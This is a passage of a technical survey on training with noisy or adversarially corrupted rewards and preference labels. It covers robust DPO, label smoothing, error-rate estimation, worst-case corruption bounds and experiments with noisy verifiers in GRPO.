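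The learner doesn't need to know the confusion matrix, but the true interval has to be the most common reading. This can hold even when most rewards are corrupted. If 70% of rewards move and they spread evenly over five other intervals, the true interval still gets 30% of the readings and each of the others gets 14%. Chen and colleagues also have a version for an unknown number of intervals. It trains several critics with different numbers of intervals and compares their training losses, which rise as the intervals get finer and level off around the correct number.

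Chen and colleagues tested both versions in 48 settings, combining four simulated robots, three interval widths and four error rates, with 50 runs per setting. Each version came within 5% of the best result in 44 settings, while the best existing method did so in about a quarter of the 48. Surrogate rewards did worse than plain PPO on two of the robots, even with the true confusion matrix. The researchers suggest this was partly because the method ignores the state and partly because they had no way to tune its scaling parameter. An unbiased correction can therefore be worse than none if it adds too much variance.

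### How flipped labels compress reward differences

For preference labels, the two error rates are equal, so J becomes 1 − 2ε. If annotators would choose response A over response B with probability p, the share of labels that favour A after random flips is

ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

*ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) proved that direct preference optimisation (DPO), with unlimited data and a flexible enough policy, learns this probability instead of p. The error is 2ε × |p − 1/2|, so it is largest for the clearest preferences. At a flip rate of 20%, a preference of 99% becomes 79%, while one of 60% becomes 56%.

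Up to this point the change is a scaling and a shift, as with binary rewards. But the Bradley-Terry model converts probabilities into reward differences by taking log-odds, and the log-odds curve is steep near 0 and 1. The flipped probability can never exceed 1 − ε, so a direct comparison can never show a reward difference larger than

log((1 − ε) / ε).

This ceiling is 2.2 at a flip rate of 10%, 1.39 at 20% and 0.41 at 40%. The table shows the effect when ε = 0.2 and annotators compare every response only with C.

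| Response | True reward | Preferred to C | Preferred to C after flips | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 99.3% | 79.6% | 1.36 |
| B | 1 | 73.1% | 63.9% | 0.57 |
| C | 0 | – | – | 0 |

The learned rewards preserve the true ranking, but compressing the differences between rewards can still change which policy looks best. A policy that produces A 30% of the time and C otherwise has a higher expected true reward than one that always produces B (1.5 versus 1), but a lower expected learned reward (0.41 versus 0.57). With a KL penalty, the best policy also depends on the size of the reward differences. With β = 1 and equal starting probabilities, the best policy under the true rewards would produce A about 55 times as often as B, but under the learned rewards only 2.2 times as often.

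The damage also depends on which responses annotators compare. Flips shrink small reward differences by a nearly constant factor of 1 − 2ε, here 0.6. Suppose a series of responses ran from C up to A, each worth 0.5 more than the one before, and annotators compared only neighbours. With unlimited labels, each difference would be estimated at about 0.30, giving A a reward of 2.96 and B a reward of 0.59. The 30% chance of A would then again have a higher expected reward than B, 0.89 to 0.59. With limited data, though, the errors in the ten estimated differences would add up.

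After the flips, the labels generally no longer fit any Bradley-Terry model. Comparing A and B directly would give an estimated difference of 1.32, while comparing each with C would give 0.79. A reward model trained on all three pairs learns a compromise that depends on how often each pair appears.

### Robust DPO and label smoothing

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, apply the unbiased loss to preference pairs. Their robust DPO replaces the DPO loss with

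[(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given − ε × loss for the reversed label] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over the flips, this equals the DPO loss on the original labels, so the compression disappears. The same formula works for training a separate reward model.

For the logistic loss, the expression simplifies. Let m be the margin, meaning the model's reward for the response labelled better minus its reward for the other. The robust loss is then

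−log σ(m) − m × ε / (1 − 2ε).

The first term is the ordinary DPO loss, and the second lowers the loss by a fixed amount for each unit the margin grows. In ordinary DPO, a pair's weight in the update approaches zero as the margin grows in favor of its label, but in robust DPO the weight never falls below ε/(1 − 2ε), which is 0.125 at a flip rate of 10% and 2 at 40%.

The bonus also applies to wrong labels. On a pair that appears only once, the loss has no minimum and keeps falling as the margin widens, whether or not the label is correct. The method relies on having many similar pairs, most of them labeled correctly, so that the correct labels outweigh the wrong ones. The theory also limits the size of the policy's parameters. A big network that can fit each pair separately has less protection against wrong labels.

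Chowdhury and colleagues proved a bound for policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on d features of the prompt and response, up to normalisation. After training on n labelled pairs, the suboptimality gap is at most of the order of

√κ / (γβ(1 − 2ε)) × √(d/n).

Here κ measures coverage. It is large if some policy's responses vary widely in a feature that hardly varies in the starting policy's responses. The factor γ is the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward differences that the model allows, so allowing larger differences weakens the bound. Robust DPO needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many pairs to reach the same guarantee as with clean labels. That is 1.6 times at a flip rate of 10%, 2.8 at 20% and 25 at 40%. The result assumes that the learner knows ε and that the starting policy's responses vary in every direction of the feature space. For neural networks in general,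 part of the bound on the parameters does not shrink with more data.

An older and simpler method, conservative DPO (cDPO), adds the two losses instead of subtracting one from the other:

(1 − ε) × loss for the label as given + ε × loss for the reversed label.

Eric Mitchell, one of the inventors of DPO, proposed cDPO in 2023. It is a form of label smoothing, which trains a model to give each label a probability of 1 − ε instead of 1. The update on a pair drops to zero when the margin reaches log((1 − ε)/ε) and reverses beyond that, so a few wrong labels can't drive the model to extreme confidence. But flipped labels already pull the learned probabilities towards 50%, and cDPO pulls them further instead of correcting for the flips. If the true reward difference is 3 and the flip rate is 10%, then with unlimited data DPO learns a difference of 1.83, cDPO learns 1.32, and robust DPO learns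 3.

Chowdhury and colleagues compared the methods on a task where GPT-2 Large, a small language model from 2019, must complete film reviews positively. A sentiment classifier supplied the true reward, and the researchers flipped 40% of the 10,000 training labels. The table gives the average reward after training. For the second row, they applied each loss to a reward model and then trained the policy with PPO.

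| Training method | Clean labels | Flipped labels, no correction | Label smoothing | Unbiased loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model and PPO | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Label smoothing made DPO worse but helped the reward model. The unbiased loss did best in both rows, although the task suits it. Before the flips, the label always favoured the review that the classifier scored higher, so no margin could be too wide. The experiment therefore does not test whether robust DPO recovers preferences of the right strength.

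They also trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, where nobody knows the true error rate. With Llama-2-7B as the policy and GPT-4 as the judge, robust DPO improved the win rate over the starting model by 51%, DPO by 46% and cDPO by 39%.

Liang and colleagues used robust DPO as a baseline for their own method, which gives a more independent test of it. They trained Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B on three datasets each and had GPT-4 judge the results. When they flipped an extra 40% of the labels, robust DPO beat DPO in all six cases, by 0.5 to 11 percentage points. With an extra 20% flipped, it won three of the six. With no extra flips, it lost all six, by 0.6 to 3.6 points. So the correction helps when errors are very common, and otherwise it may do more harm than good. Their results for cDPO were mixed, and they are harder to interpret because the formula they print for it has the two weights swapped.

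### Estimating the error rate

All of these corrections except the reward critic need the error rates as input. Wang and colleagues estimate them during training. For each state and action, the agent takes the most common observed reward as the true one and counts how often the observed reward differs from it. In CartPole and the Atari games, the estimated rates worked about as well as the true ones in most cases. In a small test problem, the estimates also tracked changes in the error rates during training, because the agent used only recent observations.

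The estimated rates worked well in CartPole even when 70% of the rewards were wrong. Majority voting alone can't explain this, because the most common reading is then the wrong one.

The method also requires the true reward to be the same each time the agent takes a given action in a given state. If the true reward is itself random, the learner cannot tell its variation from errors. Preference labels have this problem because the Bradley-Terry model treats the annotator's choice as random even without any flips. Suppose many annotators label the same pair and 80% of the labels favour A. The same labels could result if 80% of people prefer A and no label is wrong, if everyone prefers A and the flip rate is 20%, or if 90% prefer A and the flip rate is 12.5%.

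Comparing different pairs can, in principle, help estimate the flip rate ε. If the true preference on some pairs is nearly unanimous, the disagreement on them roughly measures ε. The mismatch between direct and indirect comparisons, such as the 1.32 and 0.79 above, can also help estimate it. Both approaches depend on assumptions about the true preferences. If annotators don't follow the Bradley-Terry model, their labels can look as if some were flipped.

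Natarajan et al. and Chowdhury et al. both choose the error rates by testing several values on held-out data. For the dialogue data, Chowdhury et al. tried flip rates from 0.1 to 0.4 and chose 0.1, which gave the highest accuracy on held-out labels. Accuracy depends only on which response gets the higher reward, so it gives little evidence about whether the reward differences are the right size. The chosen rate is useful for training, but it doesn't estimate how many labels are wrong. A single rate also can't be right for every pair if annotators make more errors on some pairs than on others.

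Assuming the wrong error rates does little harm when the reward is binary. If the learner uses incorrect values of FPR and FNR but gets the sign of J right, the average surrogate reward is still the true reward multiplied by a positive constant and shifted by another constant. Suppose that the true FNR is 0.3 and the true FPR is 0.1, but the learner assumes 0.2 for both. Good outputs then earn 0.83 on average and bad ones −0.17, instead of 1 and 0. The gap is still 1, and the shift matters only if the agent can change the length of an episode.

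For preference labels, Liang and colleagues point out that robust DPO is guaranteed to cancel the noise only if the assumed flip rate equals the true one. In the earlier example, with a true reward difference of 3 and a true flip rate of 10%, a learner who assumes 5% recovers a difference of 2.22, which is still closer than the 1.83 of plain DPO. A learner who assumes 15% finds no finite answer, because the loss keeps falling as the estimated difference grows. This happens because 86% of the labels still favor the better response after the flips, whereas at most 85% could do so on average if 15% had been reversed at random. Guessing too low is therefore safer than guessing too high, especially when many pairs have a clear winner.

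Liang and colleagues propose a loss that does not need the error rate. It penalises the probability the model assigns to the opposite of each label. If fewer than half the labels are flipped, the flips do not change the best solution. However, that solution gives a probability of 1 to the response most annotators would choose, so it keeps the ranking but discards the strength of the preference. To keep some of that information, they add the ordinary DPO loss with a much smaller weight, one fourteenth in their main experiments.

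## Worst-case guarantees when a bounded share of the data is corrupted

Correcting for random flips works because they affect all the data equally, but an adversary can concentrate errors where they do the most harm. Theorists who study this case limit only the amount of corruption, either as a budget C for a run of online learning or as a share α of a fixed dataset, and prove an upper bound on the true reward the learner can lose. They solved the problem first for numerical rewards, and several preference-learning algorithms reuse those solutions.

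### Online rewards and the corruption budget

For bandits, Lykouris and colleagues proved a regret bound about C times as large as the bound without corruption. Later algorithms reduced this to the bound without corruption plus a term proportional to C. Some such term is unavoidable. Suppose that one of d arms gives a reward of 1, the others give 0, and the adversary changes the good arm's reward to 0 the first C times the learner pulls it. The learner can't identify the good arm without pulling it more than C times, and it doesn't know which arm that is, so it can expect to waste on the order of dC pulls.

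He, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, proved an additive bound for a more general problem. In each round the learner sees a new set of options, and d numbers, called features, describe each one. The expected reward is a weighted sum of the features, with the same unknown weights in every round. The adversary sees the learner's choice and its reward before deciding how much to change the reward. Over T rounds, and up to logarithmic factors, the regret is at most of the order of

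d√T + dC.

Both terms match known lower bounds. With 10,000 rounds and a corruption budget of 100, each term is 100d, so the corruption term is no larger than the one for ordinary learning. An earlier bound had dC√T as its second term, which here is 10,000d. That bound guarantees nothing if the reward in each round is at most 1.

The standard algorithm for this problem fits the weights by regression, adds a bonus to each option's predicted reward based on how uncertain the prediction is, and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is large for options unlike those the learner has tried. Rewards observed for these options also move the estimate most, so corrupting them does the most damage. To allow for this, the learner would have to widen its confidence region in proportion to C, which would add to its regret in every round. This is why C multiplies √T.

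He and colleagues give each observation the weight

min(1, τ / bonus),

where τ is a threshold. A change of size c to one reward can then shift the estimate by at most τc, and all the corruption together by at most τC. Setting τ = √d/C makes this total √d, about the same as the effect of ordinary noise, so the width of the confidence region no longer depends on C. The price is that the learner partly ignores its most informative observations and takes longer to learn from them. In the rounds with reduced weights, the bonuses add up to about d/τ = C√d. Multiplying by the width of the region, √d, gives the term dC.

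The threshold depends on C, which the learner rarely knows, so the learner can use a guess instead. If C is below the guess, the bound holds with the guess in place of C. If C is above it, the regret may grow in proportion to T. A guess of √T does not increase the order of the regret bound, because dC is then the same size as d√T. He et al. proved that no algorithm can do much better, because any algorithm with the best possible regret on clean data can suffer regret proportional to T once C reaches the order of √T. This limit applies to an adversary who sees the learner's choice. If the adversary must commit to its changes beforehand, the learner can get the additive bound without knowing C by combining the algorithm with an existing method.

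### Fixed datasets and the cost of dimension

An offline learner can't try a suspicious option again. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) studies a dataset of N records, each with a state, an action, a reward and the next state. The adversary inspects the records and replaces any αN of them with arbitrary records. The environment is a linear MDP with H steps per episode, in which rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features.

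Their first result is a lower bound. However the data were collected, every algorithm has some problem on which it loses at least on the order of

dHα

with probability at least 1/4. Take 10,000 records of 100 options in a one-step problem. Some option has at most 100 records, so an adversary with α = 1% can rewrite everything the learner knows about it. The learner then can't tell whether that option is the best or the worst.

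In robust statistics, estimating a single average from contaminated data need not get harder as the dimension rises. Here the learner has many averages to estimate, and the adversary can concentrate all its corruption on one of them. The lower bound holds even if the adversary changes only rewards and knows only how often each option occurs. When the dimension d exceeds 1/α, where α is the corrupted share of the data, no useful worst-case guarantee is possible.

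The algorithm that Zhang and colleagues propose is robust least-squares value iteration. It works backwards from the last step of the episode:

1. For each record, add the observed reward to the estimated value of the next state.
2. Predict this sum from the features, using a regression method that tolerates a share α of arbitrary records.
3. If the data do not cover everything, subtract a penalty for uncertainty.
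4. In each state, choose the action with the highest remaining value, and use that value in the step before.

What this achieves depends on coverage. Uniform coverage means that the recorded features vary in every direction, by at least some amount ξ. The learner then needs no penalty, and with enough data and modest noise it loses at most about

H³α/ξ.

Because the features have length at most 1, ξ can't exceed 1/d, so even the best dataset gives an upper bound of H³dα. This matches the lower bound in d and α, but not in H. The algorithm doesn't require α as an input if the regression method doesn't.

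Uniform coverage is a lot to ask of a dataset that somebody else collected. A weaker condition compares the data with one target policy. The relative condition number, ρ, is the largest ratio between the target policy's variation in some feature direction and the data's variation in that direction. With separate options and no shared features, it is the largest ratio between how often the policy picks an option and how often the data contain it. If ρ is finite, the learner can compete with that policy by being pessimistic, which means judging each action by a low estimate of its value. Its loss is then about

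H²d√(ρα).

The square root matters when corruption is rare. At α = 1%, √α is 0.1, and halving this term requires reducing α to 0.25%.

### Why an offline learner must know α

The penalty in the partial-coverage algorithm depends on α, and Zhang and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid this dependence. Their proof uses two arms. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 records concern arm 1 and all show a reward of 1, while the other 9,900 concern arm 2 and average 0.5. If the data are clean, arm 1 is better. But if an adversary could alter 1% of the records, it may have rewritten every record for arm 1, whose true reward could be 0.

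A learner that finds the best arm whenever the data are clean must choose arm 1, and it loses 0.5 in the second case. More data from the same source do not help, because the number of samples the adversary can corrupt grows with the dataset. A tiny α does not help either, because arm 1 may make up an equally small share of the data.

A learner that knows α = 1% subtracts a penalty of about √(α/share of records) for each arm. The penalty is 1 for arm 1 and 0.1 for arm 2, leaving scores of 0 and 0.4, so the learner chooses arm 2. If the data were clean, this choice would lose 0.5 in reward. That loss is within the learner's guarantee, because ρ for arm 1 is 100 and √(ρα) is therefore 1. An online learner would instead pull arm 1 a few hundred more times.

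Ye, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation*, replaced the linear model with a general class of functions and limited the total corruption C in the dataset. Their algorithm uses uncertainty weights like those of He and colleagues. The uncertainty of a record measures how far two candidate functions could differ on it while nearly agreeing on the rest of the data. An online learner can set the weights one round at a time, but in a fixed dataset each weight depends on all the others, so the algorithm starts with equal weights and recalculates them until none changes by more than a factor of two.

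With n episodes, corruption adds about C/(n × c) to the suboptimality gap, where c measures how well the data explore the function class. For a d-dimensional linear MDP with the best possible exploration, this is dC/n, which matches a lower bound that Ye and colleagues proved. If the adversary corrupts a share α of one-step episodes by up to 1 each, dC/n equals dα, with no square root. This form of the bound requires a thoroughly explored dataset, while a more general form depends on how well the weighted data cover the best policy. Both require the learner to know C.

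For practical use, Ye and colleagues estimate the uncertainty from the disagreement among ten neural networks and tune the threshold by experiment. In 12 tests on three simulated robots with corrupted rewards or transitions, this version averaged a return of 2,213, compared with 1,084 for the same method without the weights. About two thirds of the gain came from one robot. The theorem doesn't cover this version, because disagreement among networks only approximates the uncertainty used in the proof.

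### The price of a flat logistic curve

Preference labels add a difficulty that numerical rewards don't have. Where the logistic curve is flat, a small error in how often people prefer one response over another causes a large error in the inferred reward difference.

Suppose an adversary flips 1% of the labels on a heavily labelled pair of responses. If the two responses are equally good, the share of labels favouring the first falls from 50% to 49%, and the inferred reward difference moves from 0 to −0.04. If the true difference is 5, the share falls from 99.3% to 98.3%, and the inferred difference drops from 5 to about 4.1. If the adversary instead flips the 0.7% of labels that favour the second response, the labels become unanimous and the inferred difference has no upper limit.

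Write κ for 1 divided by the smallest slope of the logistic curve over the reward differences that the model allows. (In the bound for robust DPO, κ stood for coverage and γ for that slope, so κ is now 1/γ.) If differences can be as large as z,

κ = 2 + e^z + e^(−z).

κ is 22 when z is 3, 150 when z is 5, and about 22,000 when z is 10. Most guarantees for corrupted preferences contain κ as a factor, so they are useful only when the range of rewards is small.

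Di and colleagues proved the preference counterpart of the linear bandit result. The adversary may flip up to C labels, and regret counts the shortfall of both options in each pair. The algorithm fits the rewards by maximum likelihood and gives less weight to pairs whose reward difference is uncertain. It then picks the pair with the highest sum of estimated rewards plus a bonus for uncertainty about their difference. Its regret is at most about

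κ(d√T + dC).

This is the bound of He and colleagues multiplied by κ. A matching lower bound shows that κ can't be removed for every link function, the curve that turns reward differences into probabilities. As with rewards, the learner must know or guess C, and a guess that is too low can lead to regret proportional to T.

The lower bound uses a curve that is flat everywhere. The logistic curve is flat only far from zero, and a good learner mostly ends up comparing good options with each other, where the slope is about 1/4. Di and colleagues therefore have a second algorithm that estimates the slope at each pair. If B limits the length of the vector of reward weights, so that differences are at most 2B, its regret is about

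dB^1.5 √T + κdBC + d²B²(κ² + κB).

The first term no longer contains κ, but the corruption term does, because the adversary can wait for a pair on the flat part of the curve. The corruption term is also B times larger than before. The third term is large, though it doesn't grow with T. If B = 2.5 and we ignore constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller than the old one on clean data only after about a million × d² rounds.

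### Trimmed likelihood and a pessimistic policy

Mandal and colleagues study offline learning from preferences when an attacker may rewrite both the trajectories and the labels in a share α of the pairs. They assume a linear MDP and labels that follow the Bradley-Terry model, and reduce the problem to one that Zhang and colleagues had already studied.

The algorithm first learns the reward by trimmed maximum likelihood. Ordinary maximum likelihood finds the reward that makes all the labels most probable. The trimmed version looks for the reward and the (1 − α)N pairs that fit each other best, and ignores the rest. Finding the best such subset is hard in general, so the algorithm alternates between keeping the pairs whose labels are most probable under the current reward and refitting the reward to those pairs. It stops when the fit hardly improves, which takes at most on the order of 1/α²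 rounds. Mandal and colleagues proved that the result is good enough for their guarantees, even though it may not be the best possible fit. Because the attacker can also alter trajectories, the algorithm uses a robust method to estimate how the features vary, rescales them and filters out outliers before fitting the reward.

Trimming can also remove honest labels. If two responses differ by 3, about 4.7% of honest labels favour the worse one. A learner that trims the least probable 5% of labels on such a pair discards all the honest labels favouring the worse response. The remaining labels are unanimous, so the learner pushes the estimated difference as high as the model allows. At α = 5% and κ = 22, the product κα exceeds 1, so we should not expect a strong guarantee here.

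**Uniform coverage.** If the data cover every feature direction, the estimated reward is close to the true one. The algorithm passes it to a robust offline RL method, the value iteration of Zhang and colleagues, which finds a policy using a separate part of the data. The suboptimality gap is at most about

((H³ + √(Hd)) / ξ) × α × e^(2L + √log(1/(2δα))),

where L limits the size of a trajectory's features and δ is the accepted chance of failure. As α shrinks, the last square root grows so slowly that the rate is nearly proportional to α. At realistic levels of corruption the factor is still noticeable. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, it multiplies the bound by about 14.

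The formal result includes the factor e^(2L), but the summary of rates does not. An earlier version of the theorem had no factor depending on the range of rewards. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, traced this omission to a reversed inequality in the proof and showed that a correct version of the theorem needs κ.

**Relative condition number.** Without uniform coverage, very different rewards may fit the data about equally well. The algorithm therefore builds a confidence set of every reward whose average log-likelihood falls short of the best fit by at most about 6αH√d plus a term that vanishes with more data. It then looks for a policy that does well even under the least favourable reward in the set. It scores each policy by its lead over a fixed reference policy, because comparisons reveal only differences in reward.

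To find this policy, the algorithm searches the set for the reward under which the best policy's lead is smallest. For any given policy the lead is linear in the reward parameters, and the maximum of linear functions is convex, so the algorithm can move downhill without getting stuck. At each step it runs the robust offline RL method on the current reward. That method returns a policy and an estimate of its value, but not the direction in which the value changes. The algorithm has to estimate the direction by running the method again at many randomly shifted rewards. The estimated values are themselves wrong by about √α, and the search turns this into a larger error. The gap is at most about

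κH²d√(ρα) + H^(5/4) d^(3/4) (ρα)^(1/4).

For small α the fourth root dominates. It is 0.32 at α = 1%, and halving it requires reducing α to a sixteenth of its value. The number of runs is on the order of H^(3/2)d⁵/α³. For ten features, one step and α = 1%, that is 10¹¹ runs, ignoring constant factors, so the algorithm is unusable in this form even though it runs in polynomial time.

**Generalised coverage ratio.** The third result replaces the borrowed subroutine with a new one that also returns the average features of its policy. These give the downhill direction directly, so the error stays at the order of √α:

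νκH²d^(3/2)√α.

Here ν, the generalised coverage ratio, measures how well the data cover the target policy's average features. It depends only on that average, but it penalises thinly covered directions more heavily. Neither ν nor the relative condition number is always the weaker requirement, and this result assumes both are finite. The formal statement of the rate omits κ, but the theorem behind it and the summary of results include κ. The number of runs falls to about 1/(αν).

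Mandal and colleagues tested their approach only in preliminary simulations on a large grid world and left fine-tuning language models to future work.

### When only the labels are corrupted

Zhou and colleagues get better rates from a narrower problem. Each response is a single action, the adversary can change labels but not responses, and the reward is linear in known features. Learning the reward is then ordinary logistic regression with some wrong labels. With a large dataset, the gap due to corruption is at most about

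- κα/ξ under uniform coverage
- κ√(dρα) when the data cover only the target policy.

These guarantees depend on α in the same way as the results of Zhang and colleagues for numerical rewards, with κ as an extra factor. As with numerical rewards, the learner can fit the reward and maximise it without knowing α under uniform coverage, but under partial coverage it needs a confidence set whose size depends on α.

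The second guarantee applies to RLHF with a pessimistic policy step. Ordinary RLHF lacks this step, and so does DPO, which doesn't separately represent what the data leave uncertain. For DPO, Zhou and colleagues replace ρ with the largest condition number of any policy in the class. The data must then cover even policies that nobody wants to use, and other work has shown that standard DPO needs this coverage.

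For DPO, they analyse the robust DPO of Chowdhury and colleagues, which corrects for random label flips that occur at a known rate. When random flips are the only corruption, they prove that its error falls as 1/√n with n labelled pairs in the general case, improving on the earlier proof's n^(−1/4). If an adversary can also choose labels to change, an error of order κ√α remains however large n is. R3M, which models corrupted labels as sparse outliers, has a bound on the error of the reward model but none for the policy trained on it.

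### Random flips for privacy, then an adversary

Under local differential privacy, an annotator's label is deliberately flipped with a known probability before anyone else sees it, so no single label reveals much about the person. A flip rate of 27% corresponds to a privacy parameter ε of 1. Because the flip probability is known, the learner can correct for these flips on average, but an adversary may also tamper with the labels before or after the flipping.

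Zhou and colleagues show that the order matters. If the corruption comes first, its contribution to the bound is the same as without privacy. If it comes second, that contribution is multiplied by

1 / (1 − 2ε),

where ε is the flip rate. The reason is in the correction itself. At a flip rate of 25%, the learner counts an observed 1 as 1.5 and an observed 0 as −0.5. Someone who changes a label after the flipping therefore moves the corrected value by 2 instead of 1. If the change comes before the flipping, the random flips shrink its average effect by half, and the correction restores it to its original size. In both cases the error due to limited data also grows by 1/(1 − 2ε). The learner uses the same algorithm either way and does not need to know which came first.

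Weng, He and Zhou (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, show that when privacy flips are the only errors, ordinary maximum likelihood achieves a near-optimal rate without a specially corrected loss. The learner includes the flip rate ε in the likelihood by replacing each label's probability p with its probability after the flips, ε + (1 − 2ε)p. The loss on any one label can't exceed −log ε, so a label that strongly contradicts the model has little influence on the fit. But the loss is no longer convex, even for a linear reward.

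### Does the adversary choose which labels to corrupt?

Weng and colleagues also prove a better error rate under corruption for Square χPO, a 2025 variant of DPO that fits labels by squared error and penalises large increases in a response's probability more strongly than KL does. The earlier analysis gave an error proportional to √α, and their proof reduces this to α. The proof requires the data to cover only the best policy, and it allows any finite class of policies instead of a linear model. If labels are flipped for privacy before the corruption, the error is proportional to α/(1 − 2ε).

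The adversary in this result is weaker because it cannot choose which labels to corrupt. Each label is corrupted independently with probability α, and the adversary then chooses the distribution of the corrupted labels. The preference probability for any pair can therefore be wrong by at most α, and the squared error is at most α². An adversary that chooses which labels to corrupt can concentrate on one small group of pairs and make the preferences on a share α of the data completely wrong. The average squared error is then about α, which gives a root-mean-square error of about √α.

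In the two-arm example, the weaker adversary would corrupt about one of the 100 records for arm 1, and the learner would still identify arm 1 as good. The weaker model fits careless annotators spread evenly over the data, but not a group of attackers who label only prompts on one subject.

Weng and colleagues prove similar bounds for online alignment, where the policy generates new pairs for labelling as it learns. Corruption again adds a term proportional to α. The bounds depend on how easily a single distribution could cover every policy in the class, rather than on the coverage of a dataset. The adversary can't react to earlier samples, so this result isn't directly comparable to that of Di and colleagues, whose adversary sees each pair and its label.

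### Rewards and preferences compared

The table shows only the loss that corruption causes when the dataset is large, omitting constants and logarithmic factors. For the online results, it shows the regret that corruption adds over the whole run.

| Setting | Result | What the adversary changes | Main assumptions | Loss due to corruption | Must the learner know C or α? | Can it be computed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
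| Online | Rewards: He and colleagues | Rewards of chosen options, by C in total | Linear rewards | dC | Yes, or guess | Yes |
| Online | Preferences: Di and colleagues | C labels of chosen pairs | Linear rewards, known link function | κdC | Yes, or guess | Yes, if the learner can search all pairs |
| Offline, uniform coverage | Rewards: Zhang and colleagues | Share α of records | Linear MDP | H³α/ξ | No | Yes, given a robust regression method |
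| Offline, uniform coverage | Preferences: Mandal and colleagues | Share α of pairs and labels | Linear MDP, Bradley-Terry | Nearly proportional to α, with a factor e^(2L)/ξ | Yes | Yes |
| Offline, uniform coverage | Preferences: Zhou and colleagues | Share α of labels | Linear rewards, one step, Bradley-Terry | κα/ξ | No | Yes |
| Offline, partial coverage | Rewards: Zhang and colleagues | Share α of records | Linear MDP, finite ρ | H²d√(ρα) | Yes | Yes, given a robust regression method |
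| Offline, partial coverage | Preferences: Mandal and colleagues | Share α of pairs and labels | Linear MDP, Bradley-Terry, finite ρ | α^(1/4), or √α if ν is also finite | Yes | In polynomial time, but very slowly for α^(1/4) |
| Offline, partial coverage | Preferences: Zhou and colleagues | Share α of labels | Linear rewards, one step, Bradley-Terry, finite ρ | κ√(dρα) | Yes | Yes, for a small set of responses |
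| Offline, general functions | Rewards: Ye and colleagues | Rewards and transitions, by C in total | Thoroughly explored data | C/(n × c), or dC/n if linear | Yes | Approximately |
| Offline, general functions | Preferences: Weng and colleagues | Each label with probability α | Finite policy class, Bradley-Terry, best policy covered | Proportional to α | Not to fit the labels | Only if training finds the best fit |

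A neural reward model strains or breaks four of these assumptions.

The first assumption is linearity in known features. The last layer of a reward model is linear, but the layers below it are trained on the same corrupted labels. Freezing those layers would make the features known in advance, but the true reward might then not be linear in them. The dimension d would also be high. With 4,096 features, dα reaches 1 when 0.024% of the data are corrupt, and above that share the lower bound for rewards rules out any useful worst-case guarantee.

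The second is coverage. Uniform coverage requires variation in all of those directions, and ξ is at most 1/4,096 even in the ideal case. Partial coverage is more plausible for a policy close to the one that produced the labelled responses, but optimisation moves the policy away from those responses.

Third, the rewards must be bounded. The usual loss does not prevent a network from giving two responses scores that differ by 10 or more. At a difference of 10, κα stays below 1 only if fewer than one label in 22,000 is corrupt. A developer can clip the scores, but if the true rewards really differ that much, the clipped model will misstate the difference.

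The last assumption is that honest labels follow the Bradley-Terry model. If they depart from it modestly, the guarantees still apply with a larger α, because the departure can count as corruption. If the model's preference probabilities are off by at most 0.02 on every pair, the labels look just as they would if an adversary had corrupted 2% of them at random. He and colleagues treat model error in numerical rewards the same way. An error of 0.02 in every round adds up to a corruption budget of 0.02T, so their regret bound grows in proportion to T.

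## Experiments with noisy and systematically wrong rewards

None of these guarantees covers the training of large language models, so the evidence there comes from experiments. Verifiable rewards suit these experiments because researchers can compute the true reward alongside the corrupted one. They usually corrupt a trusted checker's outputs during training, then score the trained model with the original checker.

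### How J sets the direction and speed of learning

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what fresh noise does to the advantages that GRPO assigns. Suppose that the model answers a prompt wrongly with probability p. The average observed reward is then

q = (1 − FNR) − Jp.

Each reward is 0 or 1, so the standard deviation is σ = √(q(1 − q)). Subtracting q and dividing by σ gives these average advantages in a large group:

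- right answer: (1 − FNR − q)/σ = Jp/σ
- wrong answer: (FPR − q)/σ = −J(1 − p)/σ.

The gap between them is J/σ. Training makes right answers more likely if J is positive and wrong answers more likely if J is negative. If J is zero, the expected update is zero.

For a prompt with one right and one wrong answer, p changes at the rate

−η × (J/σ) × p²(1 − p)²,

where η is the learning rate and the steps are small. Having several right and wrong answers only multiplies this by another positive factor. So p falls towards 0 whenever J is positive, and noise affects only how long that takes, which Rad and colleagues call "rate, not fate". A model that never produces a right answer (p = 1) learns nothing, even from a perfect checker.

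Noise also changes σ, so the slowdown is not simply proportional to J. For a checker with an FPR of 0.2 and an FNR of 0.1, J is 0.7. On a prompt that the model gets right half the time, the gap falls from 2 to 1.41, which is 70% of its clean value. On a prompt that it gets right one time in ten, the gap falls from 3.33 to 1.58, less than half. False negatives matter most near the end of training. Without them, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t² after t steps, but with any constant rate of false negatives it falls in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the share to a tenth then takes ten times as many steps instead of about three times.

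The result also assumes no KL penalty. With a penalty, p settles where the effect of the reward balances the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Noise weakens the reward, so p settles closer to its starting value, and the final accuracy is lower however long training lasts.

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model, to write Python programs. They randomly flipped the unit test results and trained for 1,410 steps without a KL penalty, repeating each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

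| J | FPR | FNR | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.16% |

Learning changed direction where the theory predicts. Every noisy setting was still less accurate than the clean one when the runs ended, so the runs do not show that noise leaves final accuracy unchanged.

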